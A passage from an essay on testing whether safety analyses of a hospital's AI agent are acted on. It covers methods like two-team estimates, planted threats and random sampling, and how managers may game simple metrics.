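| Two-team estimate | Software inspectors use it to decide when to stop looking, and it has been more accurate there than fitting curves to past findings; little sign of use on threat models |
| Past incidents | Shebl and colleagues and the earlier Finnish study of process plants found specific gaps with it; neither tested whether a good score predicts fewer incidents |
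| Safeguards compared with diagrams | One study of 16 analyses; no demonstrated link to accidents |
| Planted threats, and tests of understanding | Barrett and colleagues designed versions but did not run them |
| Share of analyses that changed something, expiring assumptions, a reviewer who can stop a release | Reasoning, and accidents in which these were missing |

The comparison with curve-fitting comes from *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014). It is the closest the table comes to validation, but it concerns defects in documents, where no attacker chooses which defect to exploit. The tests in the last row most directly address whether anyone acts on the analysis, and they are reasonable but unproven.

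### When a test becomes a target

People will work towards any measure once it matters to them. If the hospital pays managers according to the share of analyses that changed a design, it will get more changes, many of them pointless. Simple counts are especially vulnerable, because a manager can fake one with a line in a spreadsheet. Planted errors are harder to game, because a reviewer who doesn't know where the error is more or less has to read the analysis. Organisations should therefore prefer tests that are easiest to pass by doing the work.

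Random selection also helps, because teams can't prepare only the analyses that somebody will check. If eight of the last 40 analyses are hollow and an outsider picks five of the 40 at random to examine closely, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the five is hollow.

The hospital should keep the results out of bonuses and rankings, but managers may then ignore them. One answer is to have the results affect the agent's access instead. If an assumption has expired, the agent loses access to orders until someone has checked the assumption.

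The tests also take time and can become clutter like any other safety activity. A hospital with one agent could spend a few hours every three months reviewing incidents and expired assumptions, and bring in a second team only for a major change. If a test has run for two years without leading anyone to redo an analysis or change how they work, the hospital should make it harder or drop it.
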